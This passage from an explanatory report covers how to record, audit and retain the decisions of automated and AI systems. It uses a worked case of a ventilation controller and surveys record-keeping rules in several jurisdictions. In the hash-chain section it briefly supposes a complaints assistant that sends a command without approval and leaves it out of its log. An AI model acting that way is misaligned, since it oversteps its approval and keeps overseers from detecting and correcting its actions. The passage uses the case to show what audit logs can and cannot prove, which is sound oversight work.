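| Record | Written at 08:00:01; hash of the previous record |

Each record holds copies of small values but only the hashes of large items, such as the model file, which the university stores once. Even at a generous 10 kilobytes each, 500 records a day would take up 1.8 GB a year. Solozobov suggests three levels of detail, from a few required fields to a complete record, for systems that make too many decisions to document each one fully.

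Nobody should edit the record later. When staff correct the reading at 11:00, they create a new entry that refers to the old one, as in a bitemporal table. A complaint to the help desk should also get its own entry, with the identifier of the decision it concerns. Someone may have to add that identifier by hand, because the occupant knows only the room and the time.

### The solution to the puzzle

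With this record, the investigator can apply the rule to the values in force on 3 March, then change one value at a time:

| Values | CO2 | CO2 limit | Forecast | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All current values | 1,030 ppm | 900 ppm | 55 | Open |
| All values in force at 08:00 | 780 ppm | 1,000 ppm | 40 | Shut |
| In force, but with the corrected reading | 1,030 ppm | 1,000 ppm | 40 | Open |
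| In force, but with the new limit | 780 ppm | 900 ppm | 40 | Shut |
| In force, but with the new model | 780 ppm | 1,000 ppm | 55 | Open |

The first row made the controller look faulty. The second shows that it was not at fault, because the rule required a shut damper given the data and settings the controller had. The third row shows that the fault was in the sensor. If the sensor had reported 1,030 ppm, the same controller with the same limit would have opened the damper.

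The new model's forecast of 55 in the last row doesn't show that the old model's forecast of 40 was wrong. Only a headcount from that morning could settle that. The finding about the sensor doesn't depend on the answer, because either limit is enough to open the damper.

It does depend on the correction. The air reached the limit of 1,000 ppm only if the sensor was reading at least 220 ppm low at 08:00, three hours before staff tested it. A stored reading from the night before can help check this. If the sensor read 180 ppm at 04:00, when the air in the empty room should have been near 430 ppm, it was already reading about 250 ppm low. Matching errors before and after the decision would support the estimate of 1,030 ppm.

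Investigators can now turn from the controller to maintenance. They can ask when anyone last tested the sensor and why nobody noticed readings that no normal room could produce.

### Is the record sufficient?

The controller's step followed from a rule, but the correction at 11:00 was a judgement, and records of judgements are often less detailed. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) studies how to document the moment when an uncertain claim becomes an official status. For example, an organisation may label an item in a data set "accepted", and later readers may take this to mean "true". Brandes uses the term "decision record" only for such cases, and regards an ordinary event log as enough where nothing was in dispute. Here, the term also covers routine automated decisions.

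Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things with it. The reader must be able to explain the status, bound it (tell what it may and may not support), re-derive it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. From these four uses Brandes derives ten questions, by asking for each one which use would fail if the record left it unanswered. For the correction of the CO2 value, the answers might be:

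| Question | Answer for the correction at 11:00 |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | A technician: the sensor was reading 250 ppm low at 08:00 |
| Why was this unsettled? | Nobody had tested the sensor at 08:00, and its error may have drifted |
| What material did the decision rest on? | A comparison with a reference instrument at 11:00 |
| Who or what decided? | The facilities manager |
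| Under which rule, and how applied? | The calibration procedure: add the measured error to earlier readings |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | 1,030 ppm is the best estimate for 08:00 in the building database, until someone finds a better one |
| What does the status not establish? | That the controller received 1,030 ppm, or that it malfunctioned |
| What must stay true? | The reference instrument was itself accurate |
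| Can someone re-derive it? | The addition, yes; the test at 11:00, no |
| How can someone challenge it? | By sending evidence of a different error to the facilities department |

The seventh answer would have spared the investigator the whole puzzle.

Brandes then separates four properties that people easily confuse. Conformance means the record passes the checks a program can make without understanding the subject, such as whether every field is filled in and the dates are in a possible order. Adequacy means the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. Fidelity means the record is true, which nobody can establish from the record alone. Merits concern whether the decision was right.

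A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision it documents may still be wrong. If the technician had added 250 ppm to the wrong sensor's readings and documented this truthfully, someone could have used the record to find the mistake. If the technician had invented the reference test, the record might have looked just as good but been worthless.

To see how much automatic checks can catch, Brandes wrote three artificial records, about a data label, the release of an image and a change to a clinical-trial registry. Brandes then made 164 variants with one defect each. The first check compared each record with a schema, a formal description of the fields it must have:

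| Defect | Variants | Rejected by the schema check |
|---|---|---|
| A required section was missing | 51 | 51 |
| A field that answers one of the ten questions was empty | 60 | 0 |
| A field required for that type of record was missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record contradicted each other | 30 | 0 |

Three further checks caught the other 113, but Brandes had designed the checks and the defects to match, so this result was guaranteed and the proportions can't be generalised to real records. A more useful result is that the schema accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. The five sample records that came with the schema passed all four checks, even though two of them, one for a dispute about a label and one for a software approval, gave word-for-word the same instructions for a challenge. Brandes also rewrote one true record to hide a dissenting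 vote, and the false version passed every check.

The real data come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content and to file these statements in a public database. The database's format has room for full answers to four of the ten questions and partial answers to two. It has no place to record why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could re-derive it, or how to challenge it. The law does require platforms to tell the affected user how to seek redress, so the notice the user receives may include this information even though the public copy does not.

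Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. Only two had free text that touched on any of the four missing questions. In 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for this explanation. Under a stricter reading, 24 lacked it. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

This sample contains only 25 of the 4.7 billion statements in the database, and 23 of the 25 came from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. Nobody has tested whether readers with a sufficient record explain or challenge decisions better.

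Fidelity also depends on when the record is written. US courts judge a government agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those reasons but may not add new ones. Brandes's checks accordingly flag a record written more than 24 hours after the decision. A false date would get past this check, because the check relies on the time stated in the record.

### What a hash chain can show

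A hash chain, the method in Sharif's format for agents' logs, makes it harder to change a record afterwards. The system computes the hash of each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it: *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *entryᵢ*). A toy version with small numbers illustrates the effect. Starting from 0, multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new reading, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Then suppose someone overwrites the first reading:

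| Time | Original reading | Hash | Altered reading | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 780 | 4 | 1,030 | 60 |
| 08:10 | 785 | 36 | 785 | 26 |
| 08:20 | 790 | 63 | 790 | 44 |

Changing one reading changed all three hashes. Anyone who knows that the last hash used to be 63 can tell that the log has changed. With this toy hash function, someone could easily find a different log with the same last hash, because there are only 97 possible values. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody has published two inputs that produce the same hash.

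Someone who controls the entire log can still alter a reading and recompute every later hash so that the chain remains consistent, or delete the latest entries. The university should therefore send the newest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, every day. Only changes to entries made since the last hash was sent could then go undetected.

The hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. It would have preserved the figure of 780 ppm even though the air was at about 1,030 ppm. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who falsified records or adjusted their timing and content. A hash chain would expose this only if they changed an existing entry, for example the night before an audit.

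It also cannot show that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), by Yue Zhao and colleagues, proves this with a short argument that also works for the university's complaints assistant. Suppose the claim is that a person approved every command the assistant sent. In one case, the assistant sent ten commands, all approved. In another, it also sent an eleventh without approval and never logged it. The log and its hashes are the same in both cases, so any test that reads only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case, so a sound test can only answer "undecidable".

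Someone other than the audited party has to keep a record that could reveal the missing action. If an outside company logs each damper movement, the university can compare the two logs, matching every movement to a command and every command to a movement. Financial auditors do much the same when they ask a firm's customers to confirm what they owe and check the answers against the firm's books.

Entries also go missing when nobody is being dishonest. According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), Open Policy Agent, a tool that decides whether to allow requests from other software, holds its decision logs in memory and uploads them periodically. If the memory set aside for the logs fills up, the tool drops the oldest ones. Another system for controlling agents writes its audit entry only after returning its answer, so a crash between those two steps could leave an action with no record.

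The safer order is to store the record first and block the action if storage fails. Sharif's proposed format for agents' audit trails now requires an entry before any high-risk action. Blocking the action makes sense for a large payment but not for ventilation. The damper's controller can instead number each entry before sending it, so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the sequence.

### Why evidence is harder to complete for agents

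A system's design determines how much of a decision record it produces without extra work. Solozobov compares four types of system on six kinds of evidence: the context of a decision, its logic, the boundary between one outcome and another, signs of its quality, any override, and reliable times. A kind of evidence counts only if the design guarantees it, without added logging or analysis.

| Type of system | Kinds of evidence guaranteed | Share |
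|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| A model combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| A model with a human reviewer | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Several cooperating AI agents | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

Written rules score highest because anyone can read the logic and the thresholds. An organisation can store a trained model and run it again, but can only approximate the boundary the model has learned. Adding rules to a model provides explicit thresholds and reasons for passing a case to a person. The university's ventilation system combines a model with rules, so it would be in the second row.

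When several agents work on a task, there is no single moment of decision to record. One agent splits up the task and passes parts to others, each of which may keep its own log with no common identifier and discard its working notes when it finishes. If one of these agents runs on an outside company's service, the university can't make that company reveal the intermediate steps.

Solozobov assigned all 24 ratings by argument rather than experiment, using a framework from four earlier papers by the same author, and leaves testing on real systems to future work. If evidence that needs extra logging counts for half, the shares become 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. The order stays the same, but the model with a human reviewer moves much closer to the systems above it. The original share of zero applies only to groups of agents that delegate work, so a single assistant with a fixed set of tools may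 do better. Solozobov expects that shared identifiers and records of each delegation would make four of the six kinds of evidence partly available even for such groups, while the agents' internal reasoning and the boundary between their possible choices would remain unavailable.

Solozobov also argues that mistakes that lead to inaction leave the fewest traces, which applies even to the simplest rule if its inputs are wrong. Suppose a fraud model works from outdated data and gives a payment a score of 0.62 instead of 0.85. The payment passes, nobody reviews it, and its record looks like that of any honest purchase. A customer whose payment the system wrongly blocks, however, will usually complain. In a building, a damper that opens needlessly adds to the heating bill, but one that wrongly stays shut creates no alert or work order. An audit limited to alerts and overrides would miss the decision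 at 08:00 on 3 March, so the university should also check a random sample of decisions in which nothing seemed to happen.

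## What must be kept, for how long, and at what cost

An auditor can sample only the decisions whose records still exist. A retention schedule is an approved rule that sets how long an organisation keeps a class of records before disposing of it. The university can largely write its own schedule, but government agencies, banks and makers of high-risk AI have to follow rules from archives and regulators. These rules differ most over the material between the input and the final decision, such as prompts, intermediate results and the model itself.

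### The US rule on AI material

The narrowest of these rules is in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, from the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA). NARA approves the schedules under which federal agencies destroy records. It announced the guidance on 21 August 2026 in a *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*.

Under US law, information is a federal record only if an agency made or received it in connection with public business and has preserved it, or has reason to preserve it, as evidence of the agency's activities or for the value of the data. NARA concludes that using an AI platform doesn't create a record by itself. The material's status depends on whether the agency relies on it in a decision, uses it for official business, shares it, brings it into its own systems or has to keep it for some other legal or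 business reason.

In one of NARA's scenarios, an employee asks an AI platform some early research questions, then changes the focus of her paper and never uses the answers. She has probably created no records, even if she left the chat history switched on. But if security staff copy an employee's chat history into an investigation file, it becomes a record. Material that a service such as ChatGPT or Claude merely stores on its own computers does not necessarily count as "received" by the agency.

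Two exclusions matter for automated decisions. Commercial software such as Gemini is probably not a record unless the agency or its contractor has significantly modified it. Data that the government doesn't own, such as a data set it must return to the vendor after training, is probably not a record either.

Some records need to be kept only briefly. An intermediary record is one that an agency uses to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it once the later one exists.

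### What would remain of one decision

Suppose a federal agency uses a hosted model to rank complaints about its buildings. An officer pastes in a complaint about stuffy air, the model rates it low priority, and the officer writes to tell the occupant that nobody will come this month. Six months later, the occupant asks why nobody came.

| Material | Status under the guidance | What the agency may still have |
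|---|---|---|
| The letter | A record | The letter |
| The prompt and the model's answer | Records if the officer saved them in an agency system and used them for official business | Possibly nothing, if the agency treated them as intermediary |
| The provider's log of the exchange | Not necessarily received by the agency | Nothing, unless someone downloaded it |
| The model | Commercial software, probably not a record | Nothing |
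| The contract and general documentation | Records | The contract and the manuals |

On the loosest reading, the investigator would find a letter, a contract and some manuals. These would show which product the agency had bought and what the officer told the occupant, but not the model's input, its output or which snapshot produced that output.

A careful agency could keep much more under the same guidance. The officer relied on the answer in a decision, which counts in favour of treating it as a record. The general schedule for intermediary records also excludes records needed as evidence of decision-making, a condition that NARA's short summary omits. On that reading, the prompt and the answer belong in the file. NARA gives the example of an agency that keeps the prompts it used to search for documents under a freedom-of-information request, in case it has to describe the search in a sworn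 statement. However, each agency makes these judgements for itself, and if an officer closes the window without saving the exchange, the agency may have nothing left to assess.

NARA bases its rule on the statute, which protects evidence rather than all information. Rough notes that nobody else sees have long been outside the definition of a record, and an unused chatbot answer resembles them. The number of users is another practical reason for a narrow rule, though NARA doesn't give this reason. An official put the number of AI users across the US government at more than 3.4 million in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each sent ten prompts per working day, agencies would have more than 34 million exchanges a day to classify, most of them trivial. An agency also can't preserve model weights it never receives, but it should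 still record the model's name and the time, which takes a few bytes.

The guidance works best for the uses that NARA lists: research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions. For these uses, a person normally reads the output and writes or approves something that can be understood on its own. When software acts on the output directly, the next record may contain none of the reasoning. In the ventilation system, for example, the next record after the forecast of 40 people is the command "shut", and an agency that treated the forecast as an intermediary record could delete it a second later.

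Agencies that build their own models have to keep more than those that use hosted ones. Code and models written by or for an agency are probably records, and so are copies of agency records used in training. NARA's general schedules don't yet cover training data, so an agency needs its own approved schedule before it may delete any. Without one, it could have to keep the training data of a small in-house model indefinitely, while keeping almost nothing about a hosted model used for more important decisions.

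### Broader rules in Australia and New Zealand

Public Record Office Victoria holds that a record of a decision is not enough without a record of the technology behind it, so it recommends documenting the code, the environment and the intermediate logic. For automated decision systems and AI agents, it wants records that let someone verify that a decision was lawful, that it followed the right procedures and lines of authorisation, that any bias was dealt with, and that the information behind it was accurate and current. To meet the last requirement, the university would need evidence that the CO2 sensor was working properly on 3 March, as well as the reading itself.

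The Victorian advice doesn't define "intermediate logic". For the ventilation controller, it could mean the forecast and the row of the rule that applied. For a language model, it could mean the written reasoning, which may omit what determined the answer, or the billions of numbers the model calculates along the way, which nobody would store. The office tells agencies to list what they cannot document, such as an algorithm that a supplier won't disclose.

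The National Archives of Australia seems at first to take the opposite position to NARA. Its *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats AI-generated content that an agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record. Archives New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and public and local authority records* (2023) likewise treats outputs created using AI as public records, and asks organisations to document how they used AI and how it affected their records.

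The difference between Australia and the United States is small for everyday office work. Australian agencies may destroy low-value material as "normal administrative practice" when they no longer need it, so their staff, like staff in the United States, can delete an unused chatbot answer. The National Archives of Australia expects that agencies won't need to keep most prompts to AI office assistants.

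The Australian guidance is much stricter about systems that make decisions, or that produce final content with little oversight. Agencies should document how such a system works in general and, as far as possible, how it reached specific decisions. They should keep each decision or recommendation with its metadata, and may also need to keep the prompts, inputs and sources. Agencies that rely more heavily on a system should keep more. An agency that can't obtain the evidence should analyse whether AI is suitable for the task. It could follow this advice by refusing to buy a hosted model if the provider won't identify which model snapshot produced each answer.

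In both Victoria and the federal government, how long a record must be kept depends on its subject, not the technology used to create it. A financial report written by AI must be kept for as long as one written by an officer. This rule is simple to apply to reports, but harder to apply to a log of damper commands, which has no earlier manual equivalent.

### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

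The EU's AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping records, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain AI systems in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Period |
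|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can automatically record events that help to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor its operation | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management documents, any decisions by outside assessors, and the declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
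| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose calls for, and at least 6 months |
| 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose calls for, and at least 6 months |

Article 12 requires a system to be capable of logging throughout its lifetime, but does not require anyone to keep the logs for that long. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping them.

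The Act therefore requires general paradata to be kept for 20 times as long as the minimum for operational paradata. If it applied to the ventilation controller and the university kept logs for only six months, staff could delete the entries for 3 March on 3 September. An inquiry that opened a week later would find full documentation of the controller but no record of the decision. The university might have broken the law, because logs arguably need to be kept for longer if people dispute the system's decisions after half a year. But the Act leaves that judgement to the organisation that holds the logs.

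The controller would probably not be high-risk anyway. Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Annex III covers AI that dispatches emergency services, but its entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection. If a fraud model blocks a customer's card payment, the customer therefore can't rely on these logging rules.

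None of the four duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26, but the European Commission can now limit the first three for AI in some regulated products if product-safety law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits.

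One purpose of the delay is to allow time for technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Once the EU has listed a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to comply. Two standards on logging are relevant. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in the logs. The European standard prEN 18229-1 covers matters such as how to choose which events to log based on risk, and what to tell deployers about the logs.

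On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comments. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. If the committee meets that date, companies will have about six months to adapt their systems before the first duties apply.

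### Canada's rule for financial models

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), focuses on the model. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and ordinary statistical techniques, so it covers a simple fraud score.

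Each institution has to identify its models, including those it buys, and record at least the name, owner, developer, origin and risk rating of each. For any model with more than negligible risk, it also keeps an inventory entry with the version, the date it went into use, data sources, dependencies, approved uses, known limits, and the people who reviewed and approved it.

If the inventory records a version and a start date for every model and keeps its old entries, an investigator could tell which model was in service on the day of a disputed payment. OSFI expects institutions to keep retired models in the inventory for a period they consider "reasonable", and to retain the models and their documentation for "a set period", but it doesn't specify the length of either. The guideline also doesn't list what to log for each decision, so a bank could have an excellent inventory and still not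 know what score a particular payment received.

This lack of detail seems common. *Navigating accountability* (Cameron, Franks and colleagues, 2025) compares AI laws, regulations and frameworks from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Singapore. It finds that the texts clearly describe activities that imply keeping records, but that it can be difficult to identify which documents would be sufficient evidence. Under E-23, for example, banks are expected to monitor their models for declining performance, which requires records of past performance, but each bank has to work out what those records are. The paper suggests that research on paradata could help to identify the records needed, and that archivists will need to learn enough about AI systems to recognise the relevant material.

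### What Australian agencies do in practice

Rules have little effect if the people who understand them hear about a new system too late. The National Archives of Australia's *Check-up 2025 Whole-of-Government Summary Report* (2026) covers 175 agencies surveyed from September to December 2025, of which 87 per cent reported using AI. Of the agencies that used AI, 62 per cent consulted their information management teams when building it into business processes or decisions, and the rest, nearly 60 agencies, did not.

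The survey had no question about whether agencies keep records of what their AI does. RIMPA Global's *NAA Check-up* (2026), an article by an employee of the software company OpenText, points out that the 87 per cent figure measures only adoption. Agencies also assessed themselves, perhaps generously.

Other results suggest that many agencies would struggle to manage AI records even if they captured them. Only 24 per cent had fully implemented a metadata strategy. A quarter, up from 16 per cent in 2022, held information that had become unusable before its authorised disposal date, often because the format was obsolete or the necessary software was no longer available.

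Agencies also find it hard to destroy information on time. Only 34 per cent usually or always destroyed temporary information promptly when its retention period ended, and the most common difficulty was a lack of resources. Some delays have good reasons, such as a court case or a continuing business need.

Agencies estimated their digital holdings at about 425,000 terabytes in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Much of this rise may come from revised estimates rather than actual growth, because it would be surprising for the holdings themselves to change as the estimates did. Agencies' estimate of the permanent archives they had yet to process rose from 3,406 to 558,795 terabytes in one year, while their estimate of information outside the permanent archives fell.

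### When the law requires deletion

Keeping too much information can be unlawful, because decision records often contain personal data. A fraud record shows where someone shopped, and an override in the ventilation log identifies the caretaker on duty. Data protection laws in many countries require organisations to use personal data only for specified purposes (purpose limitation), collect no more than those purposes need (data minimisation) and keep it no longer than necessary (storage limitation).

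People in the EU can also ask an organisation to erase their data. The organisation can refuse in some cases, including when it needs the data for a legal claim or must keep them by law. A bank can therefore usually refuse to erase a fraud decision that banking law requires it to keep. No such law covers the university's damper log, so the university would have to show that it needs the data for a defined purpose. The possibility that someone might ask about the data one day would be a weak argument for keeping them indefinitely.

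Deleting data to protect privacy can also delete evidence of unfairness. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites a face-recognition system that South Wales Police used to compare passers-by with a watch list. The system deleted the images of people it didn't match. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system treated different groups fairly, because nobody could count how many people from each group had walked past without being flagged.

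The AI Act could reproduce this gap. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 requires the log to include at least the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not list inputs that led to no match. Anonymous counts by age group or sex would help, but the system would have to estimate those characteristics before deleting the images, which also raises privacy questions.

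Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so engineers can keep personal data outside it. In place of the caretaker's name, the log contains a hash of the name combined with a secret random number. A separate table contains the name and the number. When the retention period ends, staff delete that row of the table. The chain remains intact, and nobody can use the hash to check a guess at the name. This works only if the rest of the entry does not identify the caretaker, as it might if only one caretaker works nights.

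### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. Until then, OpenAI had normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered its free and paid consumer plans and most API use, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with agreements under which OpenAI stored nothing.

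OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to users who had no part in the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end the order, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs stopped on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

The publishers eventually obtained a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, after Wang ordered OpenAI to hand it over in November 2025 and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, and came from logs that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business, so at least this part of the evidence didn't depend on keeping everybody's deleted chats.

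The publishers' concern was reasonable, because nobody can sample conversations that no longer exist, and the deleted ones might have differed from the rest. But preserving a random sample of deleted chats from the start could have tested whether they differed, while still allowing most deleted chats to be erased. Organisations that record decisions should expect similar demands. If the university keeps three years of CO2 readings from one-person offices, a lawyer in an employment dispute could request them as evidence of when someone was at work.

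### How staff respond to being recorded

Records of decisions are often also records of employees. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They use "accountability capture" to mean both how organisations reshape their work so that they can record it and the effects of doing so. The idea extends Philip Agre's argument from the 1990s that companies reorganise activities so that computers can track them.

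Of the 100 respondents, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. One said that colleagues had become more careful with customers' details. Only 15 per cent thought their organisation failed to record something it should record or would prefer to, while 16 per cent said it had to record things it would rather not.

23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some described colleagues who became less active or depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Employees had reason to react this way, because 47 per cent of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance.

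One respondent reported that people had made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. This is the only case of falsified records that Chappidi and colleagues quote. They add that staff might enter information late, leave it out or classify events in their own favour.

The survey can't show how common tampering is, because its respondents came from an online platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and they may not know about, or admit to, tampering by their colleagues. Still, a single credible case justifies saving every change as a new entry and sending a daily hash to an outsider.

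Staff resistance is harder to prevent when the most useful evidence is also the most intrusive. To tell whether a caretaker read a request before approving it, an investigator needs to know who approved it and how many seconds they took. A manager could use the same two facts to rank caretakers by speed. Staff who expect this may wait 30 seconds and then approve the request without reading it, which would make the log worse evidence than if nobody had used it for ranking.

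### A retention schedule for the university

The conflicts become more manageable if the university treats different material differently, restricts who can see it and decides in advance when to delete it. Its schedule might look like this:

| Material | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| All sensor readings | 30 days | Facilities staff |
| Decision records, with codes instead of staff names | 2 years | Facilities staff and auditors |
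| The table that links codes to names | 2 years | The data protection officer, who releases a name only for an investigation |
| Records connected with a complaint or dispute | Until the case and any appeal are over | The investigators |
| Old models, code and settings | Until the last decision record that refers to them expires | Engineers and auditors |

These periods are only examples. How long to keep decision records depends on how late someone can challenge a decision, and the law may set that limit. For the ventilation system, two years would cover complaints from the current academic year and the one before.

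The last row prevents a mismatch like the one in the AI Act, where the logs may expire long before the documents. The opposite mismatch occurs if staff delete a model while decision records still refer to it, because those records then contain the hash of a file that no longer exists. The university replaced its old occupancy model on 20 May, so staff should keep the old model for two years after that, until the last decision record that refers to it expires.

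Archives in several countries recommend selecting records by risk, which limits the volume but requires someone to judge the risk before anything has gone wrong. Leaving a damper shut at 08:00 on 3 March was a routine decision, so if the controller had kept details only of decisions that looked risky at the time, the inquiry would have had no details of it. The university should therefore set the level of detail for a whole class of decisions, based on the harm that a wrong one could do, and keep at least a short record of every decision in the class. Full decision records would take up less than 2 GB a year, so storage costs are no reason to leave any out. For a hospital's operating theatres, the university might keep all the sensor readings for years.

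Restricted access protects staff only if the university enforces it against managers as well as outsiders. The university could ban the use of logs to assess performance in its staff agreements, and it could record every request for a name. These measures would make some legitimate supervision harder. For example, a caretaker who approves everything in two seconds might go unnoticed until an investigation. Auditors could catch this earlier by checking the coded records for such patterns and asking for a name only when they find one.

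Deleting records on fixed dates requires software, since two-thirds of Australian agencies don't usually delete records promptly. The software must also be able to suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a dispute, and help desk staff must know how to trigger the suspension.

Each time the software deletes a batch of records, it should write a short entry giving their class, the dates they covered, the rule that applied and the time of deletion. Without this entry, an investigator who finds no records for 3 March can't tell whether they expired on schedule, the logger failed, or someone removed them after hearing about the inquiry.

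## Keeping retired AI systems usable

Under its retention schedule, the university keeps the old occupancy model for two years after replacing it on 20 May. Even if the file is undamaged, it may become unusable during that time because the software that reads it has changed or disappeared.

### Preserving the ability to reproduce a record

A digital letter is stored on disk as a string of bits, which software turns into readable text each time someone opens the file. Duranti (2006), in *The Future of Our Memory*, concludes that nobody can preserve a digital record, only the ability to reproduce it. The archive therefore has to keep the bits, software that can interpret them, and instructions for combining the two. Duranti adds that the original no longer exists, so readers have to judge authenticity from information outside the record. For the occupancy model, that information could be the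 hash in the March log and a list of everyone who has been responsible for the file.

Interactive systems are harder to preserve because they lack a fixed form and unchangeable content, two features that Duranti (2002) lists for an electronic record. Suppose a screen in the facilities office calculates its display whenever someone opens it. On 3 March it showed the 08:00 reading as 780 ppm until 11:00 and as 1,030 ppm afterwards, and neither display ever existed as a file. To reproduce the earlier one, an archive needs the program, the data as they stood at the time, and the user's request. It may also need replies from systems that the university doesn't control. Alternatively, the university can save a fixed copy of each display, which is a stable record, but users can't run new queries on it.

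### Four things an archive can keep

A running copy of a system lets an investigator change an input and see how every part responds, including in ways nobody documented. It could show how long the controller waits for a late forecast before it applies the rule. It is also fragile, because it needs compatible hardware, drivers (the programs through which an operating system controls hardware), valid licences and outside services all at once. If the copy queries today's timetable service about 3 March, it may get an error or the wrong timetable, so staff have to substitute a recorded reply. Someone also has to maintain the copy. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) notes that researchers have little incentive to keep a model working once its funding ends or its creators leave.

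A smaller package contains the model's weights, its code and test cases, which are saved inputs with known outputs. The investigator can give the old occupancy model its inputs from 08:00, confirm the forecast of 40 people, and then change the inputs one at a time. This requires only the preprocessing code, a few libraries and a program that reads the model file. But the package can produce a wrong forecast without an error message. If someone has since changed the preprocessing to count staff as occupants, the model will still run and might forecast 46. A test case with a known output of 40 would expose the mistake.

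Logged inputs and outputs show what the system did, and almost any computer can read them if they are in plain text. They can't show what the model would have forecast from a different timetable. If a field is missing or staff delete the logs too early, usually nobody can recover the data.

A written description can explain what the system was for, what its terms meant and who approved it. Readers need little more than knowledge of the subject to use it, but it describes what the designers intended and leaves out whatever they took for granted.

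| What the university keeps | What it can show about 3 March | What it depends on | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running copy of the controller | How the whole system responds to a different reading, limit or forecast | The controller's hardware or an emulator; the supplier's licence; recorded replies from the timetable service | The licence expires, or the copy contacts a service that has changed |
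| The old occupancy model and its code, with test cases | Which inputs led to the forecast of 40 | A program that reads the model file; the March preprocessing code and libraries | It runs but gives different forecasts |
| The decision record | That the controller received 780 ppm and a forecast of 40, and followed its rule | A readable file format; links between entries | A field is missing, or staff deleted the record |
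| A written description | That the damper should open at 1,000 ppm or 50 people, and who approved this | A reader who knows the terms | It describes a later version, or omits a setting |

The university should secure the decision record first, because the other three can't supply the inputs from that morning. It should secure the old model next, because only the model can help explain the forecast. A running copy of the whole controller would add little here, because anyone can apply a three-row rule by hand. A running copy would be more useful for a system whose parts interact in ways people can't work out on paper, such as a group of AI agents.

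### Containers and emulation

One of the two main ways to keep old software running is to put it in a container, which packages a program with its libraries and settings so that it behaves much the same on different computers. The container still uses the host computer's graphics driver and the core of its operating system, so an upgrade to either can stop the program from working. Staff should save the finished container as well as the instructions for building it, because rebuilding it usually means downloading the libraries again, and by then they may have changed or disappeared.

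An emulator is a program that imitates another computer's hardware, so that old software can run on it unchanged. An archive that uses one doesn't need the old machine, but it still needs the old operating system and permission to use it. Emulation is also slow. This hardly matters for an IBM 7094, a computer from the early 1960s that ran at about 450,000 cycles per second, because any laptop is thousands of times faster. There is no such spare speed for a large language model that needs today's fastest processors. The archive will probably have to move the model's weights to newer software instead, and use test cases to check that the outputs haven't changed.

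### File formats for models

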